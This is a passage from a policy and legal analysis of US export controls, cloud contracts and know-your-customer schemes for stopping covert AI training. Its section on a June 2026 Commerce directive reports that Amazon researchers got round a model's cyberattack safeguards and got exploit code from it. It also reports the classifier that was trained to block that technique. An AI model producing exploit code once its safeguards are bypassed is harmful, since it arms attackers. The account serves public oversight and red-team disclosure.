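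The scope of the exception is uncertain. According to Katten, the preamble separately states that operators already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Chips already delivered

Under the old advice, a data center that had received its chips lawfully could rent them to almost anyone. Under the new rule, if a foreign data center later starts providing covered companies with computing power above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever owns or operates the data center, or otherwise makes the transfer, must get the license. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that American operators abroad are not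 exempt.

This can turn a cloud provider's suspicion about an existing account into a legal duty to act. For example, a provider in Norway might rent 1,000 H100s to a local company and learn six months later that a firm in Shenzhen has bought that company. The customer would then be a covered company, so the provider would have to get a license or reduce the service below the threshold. The rule allows no grace period for arrangements that begin after its publication.

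Operators can't easily plead ignorance of this duty. A supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorization, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. According to Katten, both notices must be in writing. If the operator still serves a Chinese developer, BIS can use the notices as evidence of what the operator knew.

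If the operator ignores the rule, the United States can stop new shipments and use General Prohibition Ten against companies that knowingly service the chips, but it still cannot switch the machines off.

### The deadline for existing services

Data centers that were providing covered companies with computing power above the threshold before November 19, 2026 have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to close an account that BIS would eventually have approved.

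The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the data center will "face future export restrictions", which BIS does not specify. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that makes a license necessary, although BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. An operator that has all the chips it needs might accept the risk of restrictions, since they would hurt it far less than they would hurt an operator that plans to expand or to replace its chips in a few years.

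The deadline gives Chinese customers three months' warning. A developer partway through a training run can use that time to finish it or move it to another provider. BIS accepted this delay for services that had operated openly under the agency's earlier advice. Giving the same notice to a customer that had lied about its identity would be harder to justify.

### Licenses for five countries

Section 744.24 depends on what a supplier knows, but a separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil regardless of the supplier's knowledge or who will use the chips. BIS considers there to be an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to barred users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Holland & Knight describe a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception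 for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

When BIS decides on an application, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how much the country cooperates on enforcement, according to another article in The National Law Review (2026). Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

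The license requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, their parents and any other end users, and listing the type, number and TPP of the chips. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve one. But if the American company rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese developer from its Malaysian site, section 744.24 still applies.

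If the start-up ordering 4,000 H100s were in Malaysia, its supplier would now need a license however serious it judged the red flags to be, and BIS would examine the order before the chips left. Officials could then stop a shipment that a careless or dishonest supplier would have sent. The requirement also delays every honest buyer in the five countries unless it is American-owned. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

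### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the rule was never limited to chips that such an entity received. Under this reading, a license was also required if the entity was the real purchaser, or if it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

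A supplier has to apply both this test and the new one, because this one measures a share and the new one measures an amount, so they can give different results. In a data center with 4,000 H100s, covered companies reach the new threshold with 758 chips, well before they have half. In one with 600 H100s, they could use every chip without reaching the threshold, but a single Chinese company renting 400 of them would be the primary user under the older rule.

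The consequences for past deals could be large. Operators in Southeast Asia built data centers for Chinese tenants while BIS's old advice still stood, and BIS now says that many of the exports behind those data centers were unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban presented as a clarification. A company that relied on the old advice could hardly have known that BIS would later read the rule this way, so it would have a strong argument against a penalty for past shipments, though not for one made today.

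Nvidia seems to have adopted the 50% figure in its own sales policy. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. That policy alone would be too lenient for a large data center, because the new threshold can apply at a much smaller share.

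### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out computing power is a service, and critics doubt that the act covers it.

BIS argues that it is still regulating chips. It has long required licenses based on how someone will use an item, and it calls the new section "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where a chip crosses a border and the supplier needs a license because it knows of a use that BIS has prohibited.

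The rule's legal basis is weaker for chips that an operator already holds. The chips stay in place under the same owner and only the user changes, so BIS has to call this a transfer in order to regulate it. WilmerHale argues that, to the extent the rule requires a license for providing computing capacity itself, it makes a significant exception to BIS's widely cited advice.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its legal position. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips through cloud services, and BIS apparently supported it because it believed it needed the extra power. Congress described the bill as expanding the department's statutory authority. A company that challenged the rule could cite both BIS's support and Congress's description as evidence that the 2018 act doesn't grant this power. BIS could reply that an agency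 may support a bill to remove doubts about a power it already has.

The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could settle part of the question through the annual defense bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to it: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, but the White House added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). These provisions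 might give BIS the authority that critics say it lacks, depending on their final wording, but Congress still has to pass the defense bill.

Until Congress or a court resolves the dispute, a chip supplier gains little from doubts about the rule's validity. It faces heavy penalties if it ignores the rule and the rule turns out to be valid, and the requirement that applies to it, a license for new shipments, is the one BIS can defend most easily. A foreign data center operator told to close a paying customer's account has a better legal argument and more reason to use it.

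## Government orders against a named company

A supplier's own duty to cut off a customer depends on what the supplier knows. Officials may know more, from intelligence reports or a failed inspection, and can issue an order against a particular company. The supplier then has to obey even if its own checks found nothing wrong, and it may never see the evidence.

Five kinds of US order could cut off a covert developer or restrict its supplies. BIS issues or publishes four of them, and the Treasury Department imposes the fifth, blocking sanctions. Officials don't have to prove a violation to use any of them. A risk of future conduct can be enough for an is-informed letter, a temporary denial order or an Entity List entry.

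| Order | What officials must show | Who decides | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | An "unacceptable risk" that items will go to a restricted use or user | BIS, sometimes after a committee vote | When the company receives notice | Until BIS withdraws it | BIS withdraws it; a license can lift it for particular sales |
| Unverified List | Officials could not confirm that the recipient is genuine | BIS | On publication | Until BIS can verify the company | A satisfactory check |
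| Temporary denial order | An "imminent violation" | An Assistant Secretary of Commerce | On issue, without a hearing | Up to 180 days, renewable | Expiry or a successful appeal |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is, has been or may become involved in harmful activities | A committee of several departments, by majority | Usually on publication | Indefinitely | A unanimous committee vote |
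| Blocking sanctions | Reason to believe that the company meets the criteria in an executive order | The Treasury, usually after consulting other departments | Immediately | Indefinitely, if the President renews the emergency each year | A petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit |

### Is-informed letters

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a company that it now needs a license for stated items, customers or destinations, even if the general rules require none. The EAR give several grounds for sending one, including an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to a military-intelligence use or user in a country of concern, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The November 2026 rule added a ground for rented computing power. BIS can now require a license because specified items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a data center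 that serves covered companies above the threshold, according to the National Law Review.

The EAR do not define "unacceptable". BIS can consider both the likelihood of diversion and the harm it would do, so a modest chance of serious harm may be enough. BIS also does not have to show that the supplier knew about the risk, which makes the letter useful against a front company with convincing paperwork.

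BIS can act within hours, because the EAR let it give notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. But the letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS orders Nvidia to stop supplying a customer, that customer could still buy from a reseller until BIS writes to the reseller too. The government does not publish these letters, and they often come before public restrictions on the same parties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Secrecy helps investigators, though a customer may guess the reason when its order stalls.

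BIS used this power on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, with a TPP of about 2,368, or 15% of the H100's, so that it would fall just below the limits in the export rules. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials worried that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer, but they did not have to show that any buyer had done so.

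Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia said it would take $5.5 billion in charges and that its shares fell 6%. The government also restricted AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Because the restrictions applied to products, they affected every Chinese buyer, including those under no suspicion.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant it licenses. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider license applications for the much faster H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government's view of acceptable risk had changed a great deal in nine months.

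### The Unverified List

BIS adds a foreign company to the Unverified List when officials cannot confirm that it is a legitimate and reliable recipient of exports (its "bona fides"). This happens when they cannot satisfactorily complete an end-use check (a visit to see whether exported items are where they should be and used as declared) for reasons outside the US government's control. The company may have left its registered address or be unable to show officials the chips it bought. Its government may also have refused to let the officials in, in which case they can infer little about the company itself.

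A listing is the weakest of the five orders because it does not forbid sales or create a general license requirement. Exporters can no longer use license exceptions for the company. Before a shipment that needs no license, they must also get a signed statement from the company agreeing to follow the EAR and cooperate with end-use checks. Suppliers should also treat the listing as a red flag.

Being listed changes little for a buyer in China, because advanced chips already need a license to go there. It matters more for a start-up in a country that chips can enter without a license. If the start-up that ordered 4,000 H100s were listed, its supplier could still ship them after obtaining the statement and resolving the red flags. BIS removes a company from the list when it can verify the company.

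Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if the company's government has prevented a check for 60 days. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List. A developer protected by its government could therefore have about four months before the Entity List process begins, which is longer than a 100-day training run.

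Officials who inspect a data center can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with shipping records, but they cannot tell from the racks who is renting the chips.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order bars a named party from some or all dealings in items covered by the EAR. BIS has to show an Assistant Secretary of Commerce that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". BIS can get the order without telling the target or holding a hearing.

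Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Temporary denials*, a violation may be "imminent" "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS need not know when it will happen. BIS can rely on the general circumstances of an investigation if they show that future violations are likely. It can support that claim by showing that the violation under investigation is "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again, rather than technical or negligent".

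Evidence of concealment counts for more than evidence of a paperwork mistake. If investigators find that a start-up has sent one batch of H100s to Shenzhen under a false description and ordered another, BIS could ask for a denial order before the second batch leaves, even if it has not yet won a case about the first. But a secret training run would not be enough by itself, because the violation must concern export law.

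The order is public and warns suppliers everywhere to stop dealing with the target in US-origin items. Officials can extend it to related companies, which makes it harder for the target to buy through an affiliate.

A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. To renew it, BIS must apply at least 20 days before it expires. The target can object until seven days before expiry and can ask for a hearing. A renewal can last another 180 days, or up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations. The regulation sets no limit on the number of renewals.

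The target can also appeal at any time. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce then has five more to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the Under Secretary can uphold it if there is "reason to believe" that it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. An honest company could therefore lose about three weeks of deliveries to a mistaken order, even if it appealed on the first day and won.

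### The Entity List

The Entity List works more slowly and has no expiry date. Under the standard in BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), the government can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has taken part in activities that run against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so in future.

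Officials must be able to state the facts behind their suspicion. The standard's wording resembles the test US courts use when police briefly stop a person on suspicion, which requires less evidence than an arrest. The activities need not be illegal, so the standard could cover a law-abiding developer if officials have specific facts suggesting its model will help a foreign military. A large electricity bill would probably not be enough, because officials can't infer the model's purpose from it.

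The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury taking part where appropriate. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. A member department proposes a listing, and the Commerce Department, which chairs the committee, circulates the proposal.
2. The committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company.
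3. A department that disagrees can take the matter to a higher committee, then to a review board and finally to the President.
4. BIS publishes the change. The committee can instead decide to inform a party individually, in which case its chair prepares an is-informed letter.

The 30 days do not include the time officials need to gather evidence, and a dispute between departments can cause further delay. If a shipment is due to leave tomorrow, BIS would do better to send a letter or ask for a denial order.

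Once a company is listed, suppliers need a license for the items specified in its entry. According to BIS, this applies whether the company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so the company cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a middleman. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for example if several listed companies use it, which helps against a covert developer that keeps registering new companies at the same office.

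Removal is much harder than listing. It requires a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list unless another escalates the dispute and wins. The company can submit a written request with supporting information, but it cannot use the EAR's ordinary appeal procedure if the committee refuses. The committee does sometimes remove companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee removed Arrow China Electronics Trading after receiving new information about the company's relationship to several listed aliases and promises of better export compliance.

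In 2025, BIS wrote a rule extending listings to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule until November 9, 2026.

### Blocking sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The President defines in an executive order what conduct can lead to sanctions, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control names the companies that meet those criteria.

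The Treasury needs reason to believe that a company meets the criteria, and it can use classified evidence. It gives no advance warning, because the company could use the time to move its money. The Treasury then freezes any of the company's property that is in the United States or held by American companies or individuals. Americans may not provide the company with goods, services or funds without a license. The same restrictions automatically apply to any company that is at least 50% owned by blocked parties.

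These powers would be the most effective way to close a covert developer's account with an American cloud provider. A foreign provider is generally not bound in the same way, but it risks being sanctioned itself if it gives a blocked company substantial help, and its bank may refuse to handle the payments.

The main obstacle is that an executive order must cover the conduct. The existing order on malicious cyber activity covers hacking and the theft of trade secrets, so it might apply to a developer that stole another company's model. Secretly training a model would not alone meet its criteria. The President could declare a new emergency and write broader criteria, but that is a much larger step than adding a name to an existing program.

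A sanctioned company can ask the Treasury to remove it from the sanctions list on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. It can also sue, although judges give the government considerable freedom in national security cases.

### Which orders reach rented chips

BIS's orders rest on the EAR, which traditionally cover goods, software and technology. Under the agency's old advice, they do not cover renting computing power. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support this reading and are still on the agency's website. On this reading, a company on the Entity List may still be allowed to rent thousands of H100 chips even if it cannot buy any.

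The November 2026 rule partly closes this gap, but only for covered companies. A listed company in Singapore with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau is not covered, so it could still rent 5,000 H100s in Japan for its own use without triggering section 744.24. The Entity List works much better when the listed company operates the data center itself, because the operator needs new chips and replacement parts.

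The Unverified List does not cover rented computing power. A temporary denial order goes further than either list because its standard terms also bar others from servicing exported items that the target owns or controls. The terms also forbid the target from benefiting "in any way" from transactions in such items, and BIS could argue that this includes renting an exported chip. A cloud provider could reply that its service is not a transaction in the chip.

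Under the ground added in November, BIS can use an is-informed letter to stop chip deliveries to a data center because of who rents its machines, even if the supplier doesn't yet know who the renter is. Its power over chips already installed there remains less certain.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department tested the limits of the is-informed letter in June 2026 by using one to restrict access to two AI models made by the American developer Anthropic. The case is the most detailed public example of how a cut-off by letter works, although it did not involve a covert developer or chip sales.

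Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials about the findings. Officials may also have been concerned that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on one unnamed source, that officials suspected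 this.

Officials and Anthropic argued for much of June 12 about what to do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

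The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied until further notice. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

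The order's term "foreign person" included foreign nationals inside the United States, because US export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer at an American bank and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreigners and disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

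The government gave two legal grounds. The first was the military-intelligence provision of the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

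The Amazon findings were weak evidence for the first ground. They showed that someone could get around a safeguard, but not that a foreign intelligence service had done so or was likely to. Evidence of Chinese access to Mythos 5 would have been more relevant, but the government did not publish any. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the bypass.

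Anthropic also disputed how much the bypass mattered. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but if its tests were right, an attacker could have used another model. Mayer Brown was more sympathetic to the government's concern about military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but called a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

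On June 18 four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. In their letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required for controls on emerging technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

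The cut-off ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" using Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the government was most worried about who could use the models, since Fable 5 was available to the public while Mythos 5 went only to a short list of known organisations.

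Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded the company's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The letter also reserved the right to reimpose the controls but, as Spencer Fane points out, did not define what would justify doing so or promise a hearing first.

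The directive treated remote access to a model as an export. If that reading is lawful, BIS may be able to send a cloud provider a similar letter about renting out computing power, even below the threshold in the November rule. A provider could challenge such a letter by citing BIS's earlier advice.

A provider told to close one identified account could do so in minutes without affecting anyone else. But a letter naming a company in Shenzhen would be much harder to comply with if that company rented computing through a front in Singapore, because the provider would have to work out which account to close. If its ownership records were poor, it might have to choose between suspending innocent customers and leaving the named company connected.

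## When a supplier may stop by its own choice

A supplier can cut off a customer without a legal duty or a government order to do so. A chip seller can turn down a sale it is uneasy about, and a cloud provider can suspend an account if the contract allows it, without showing that the customer has broken any law. If an American company is secretly but lawfully training a model in Texas, its supplier's decision to cut it off may be the only quick way to stop the training.

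### What cloud contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability (AWS, 2026). An email counts as notice as soon as AWS sends it. The word "could" makes this test easier to meet than the "high probability" test in the EAR. A customer that seems to have given a false name might be committing fraud, and one that seems to have a hidden parent company in Shenzhen might expose AWS to a penalty.

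A large, unexplained training run fits these grounds less easily, because the agreement doesn't forbid training in secret. AWS could still end the agreement without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. A developer could complete 30% of a 100-day run in that time. It would then have another 30 days after termination to retrieve its data, including the partly trained model. AWS doesn't promise this retrieval period to a customer it removes for cause.

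Google Cloud (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy before it suspends them. It can suspend a customer immediately for using the service in breach of export control laws, and can end the contract at once if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has violated those laws. Google has revised these terms several times since October 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such changes, Google can now also terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be corrected. A customer's lie about who owns it might count as such a breach.

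Google can investigate a customer more fully than AWS can before cutting off service. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when investigating a possible breach of its policy. AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to provide the service or comply with the law, so its staff would have to rely mainly on account and usage records.

Large customers may have different terms. Google's standard terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement, and a company renting enough chips to train a frontier model has good reason to negotiate one. It might ask for longer notice or tighter limits on when Google can suspend service.

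Under the standard contracts, neither provider risks much by making a mistake. Both exclude liability for lost profits and cap most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. AWS lifts its cap for customers in the EU if AWS was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s at an assumed price of $2 an hour each. The customer pays $192,000 a day, and a run to 10^25 FLOP would take about ten weeks and cost $13.4 million. If the provider wrongly suspends the account halfway through, the provider's liability is capped at the $6.7 million paid so far, and the customer would struggle to recover even that because the contract excludes most of the customer's losses. The provider would also lose the remaining $6.7 million in rent, so lost business is a stronger reason to hesitate than the risk of a lawsuit.

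When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the workloads and locks the users out. On May 19, 2026, an automated action by Google wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Khanduri and De Arkland report on Railway's blog that Google restored access ten minutes after Railway identified the problem, but every machine was still stopped and the disks were inaccessible. Full service returned at 07:58 the next morning, according to Webhosting.today (2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had given no public explanation.

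A covert developer that kept its only copies of a model in a suspended account could not simply resume the run elsewhere. But when Railway's account was suspended, its customers also lost service, even those whose software was running on other companies' machines. If a covert developer rents through a middleman, suspending the middleman's account could likewise cut off all of the middleman's other customers.

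### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft took much longer to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit in 2025, because it investigated first. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a vast number of phone calls by Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people.

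Microsoft announced a second review on August 15 and brought in an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not look at the stored material, to respect the customer's privacy. The records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including its account of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit.

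Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after the newspaper report. According to *The Guardian*, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. In 50 days, a covert developer that learned of a similar inquiry would have time to copy its model elsewhere or finish half of a 100-day training run. Microsoft could have suspended the services while it investigated, but it would have been acting against a government customer based on press reports.

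The reviewers could support the allegation without opening the customer's files because a newspaper investigation had already shown them what to look for. A provider that suspects a hidden training run may have similar records but no such investigation to guide it.

### Refusing to sell chips

A chip seller can refuse a new order without a contract clause that allows it. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, but a dominant company has less freedom in the EU, where competition law can treat an unjustified refusal to supply as an abuse. A seller can refuse one buyer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, or set conditions for all buyers.

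Nvidia reportedly began setting such a condition in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that its sales staff told cloud companies that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. The condition applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. According to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, CNBC reported in November a 50% limit on renting to Chinese companies. CNBC's sources were two people familiar with private communications, and Nvidia did not respond to its questions.

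The reports differ on what Nvidia counts. CNBC describes a share of chips, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes a share of revenue. An operator could rent most of its chips, the older ones, to Chinese customers and still earn most of its revenue by renting newer chips to everyone else. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, so buyers may not have a written definition to check.

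The policy does not require the supplier to suspect anyone. An operator with 60% Chinese customers loses access to new chips even if every customer is open about its identity and uses the chips lawfully, while an operator with 40% can keep buying even if one of those customers is hiding a large training run. The policy may also encourage concealment. If a front company in Singapore counts as non-Chinese, it helps the operator meet its quota, so the operator has a reason not to ask who owns it.

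The condition could still reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. One Singapore provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* suggests that some data centers might have to cut back. Nvidia has also more than halved the number of Asian companies authorized to buy its chips.

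### Tracking chips after the sale

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The operator installs a program that reads technical data from its servers and sends it to Nvidia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

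According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia uses these data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are in an authorised place. Delays can reveal location because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. An operator could slow the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

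This works only if the reply comes from the right chip. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can use cryptography to confirm that a component is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It cannot do this on the H100's generation. The article also notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tracking would help catch a smuggler who moved servers from Malaysia to China, but it would not detect a Chinese developer renting the same servers over the internet.

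Nvidia has not announced a start date or said what it will do when an operator fails a check. It cannot switch the chips off. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted the company as saying that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia's remaining options are to refuse new orders and withhold support. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

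### Proposals for know-your-customer checks

Several proposals would set rules for cloud providers so that they don't each have to decide alone what to do about a suspicious customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on any customer whose total computing use approaches a set number of FLOP. Egan and Heim would start the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time, and review it regularly. The provider would identify the customer's directors and owners, ask for a general description of the project, and compare that description with how the customer used the chips.

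Egan and Heim list signs that might make a customer "high-risk", such as requesting far more computing power than current leading models need, having unclear funding, or transferring large amounts of data to or from a country of concern. A provider might also notice usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model. The provider would report a customer that matched the government's high-risk profile, but would not automatically cut it off. It would refuse service where a rule required it, for example to companies on the Entity List if the government extended the export rules to cover them.

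Heim and colleagues go further and would give providers a role in enforcing AI regulation generally. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding for specified violations. A provider might refuse computing power to a developer without a required license, or disable an AI system that was breaking the rules. Their scheme would cover American customers and the provider's own AI projects, so it could apply to a secret run in Texas if Congress passed a law that the run violated.

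In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days of learning of it, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department adopted the rule. The identity checks also rested on a 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) still described more extensive customer checks as something new controls on remote access would require.

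| Proposal | Refuse or close the account | Report to the government | Keep watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | If a rule bars the customer | If the customer matches a high-risk profile | All customers near or above the threshold |
| Heim and colleagues | If the customer breaks a rule or lacks a required license | As the law requires | Usage records and checks on large workloads |
| Commerce Department, 2024 | If the provider cannot verify a foreign customer, or the department bars it | If a foreign customer may be training a covered model | Accounts awaiting verification |

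None of these proposals would make suspicion of a hidden training run enough to justify closing an account. That seems right for a scheme with low reporting thresholds, since many customers with unusual funding or sudden growth are doing nothing wrong. But if the government is slow to respond to a report, the provider would have only its contract to rely on.

A developer could try to avoid the checks by dividing its work between providers. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring", where bank customers break up large cash payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. They propose that providers share information to catch developers who do this, but warn that US competition law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

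### How banks handle suspicion

American banks have to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves certain crimes. They generally have 30 days from first detecting the facts to file the report. The law forbids them to tell the customer about the report and protects them from being sued for making it. They don't have to close the account. If police want to keep tracking the money, they can ask the bank in writing to keep the account open, and the bank decides whether to agree.

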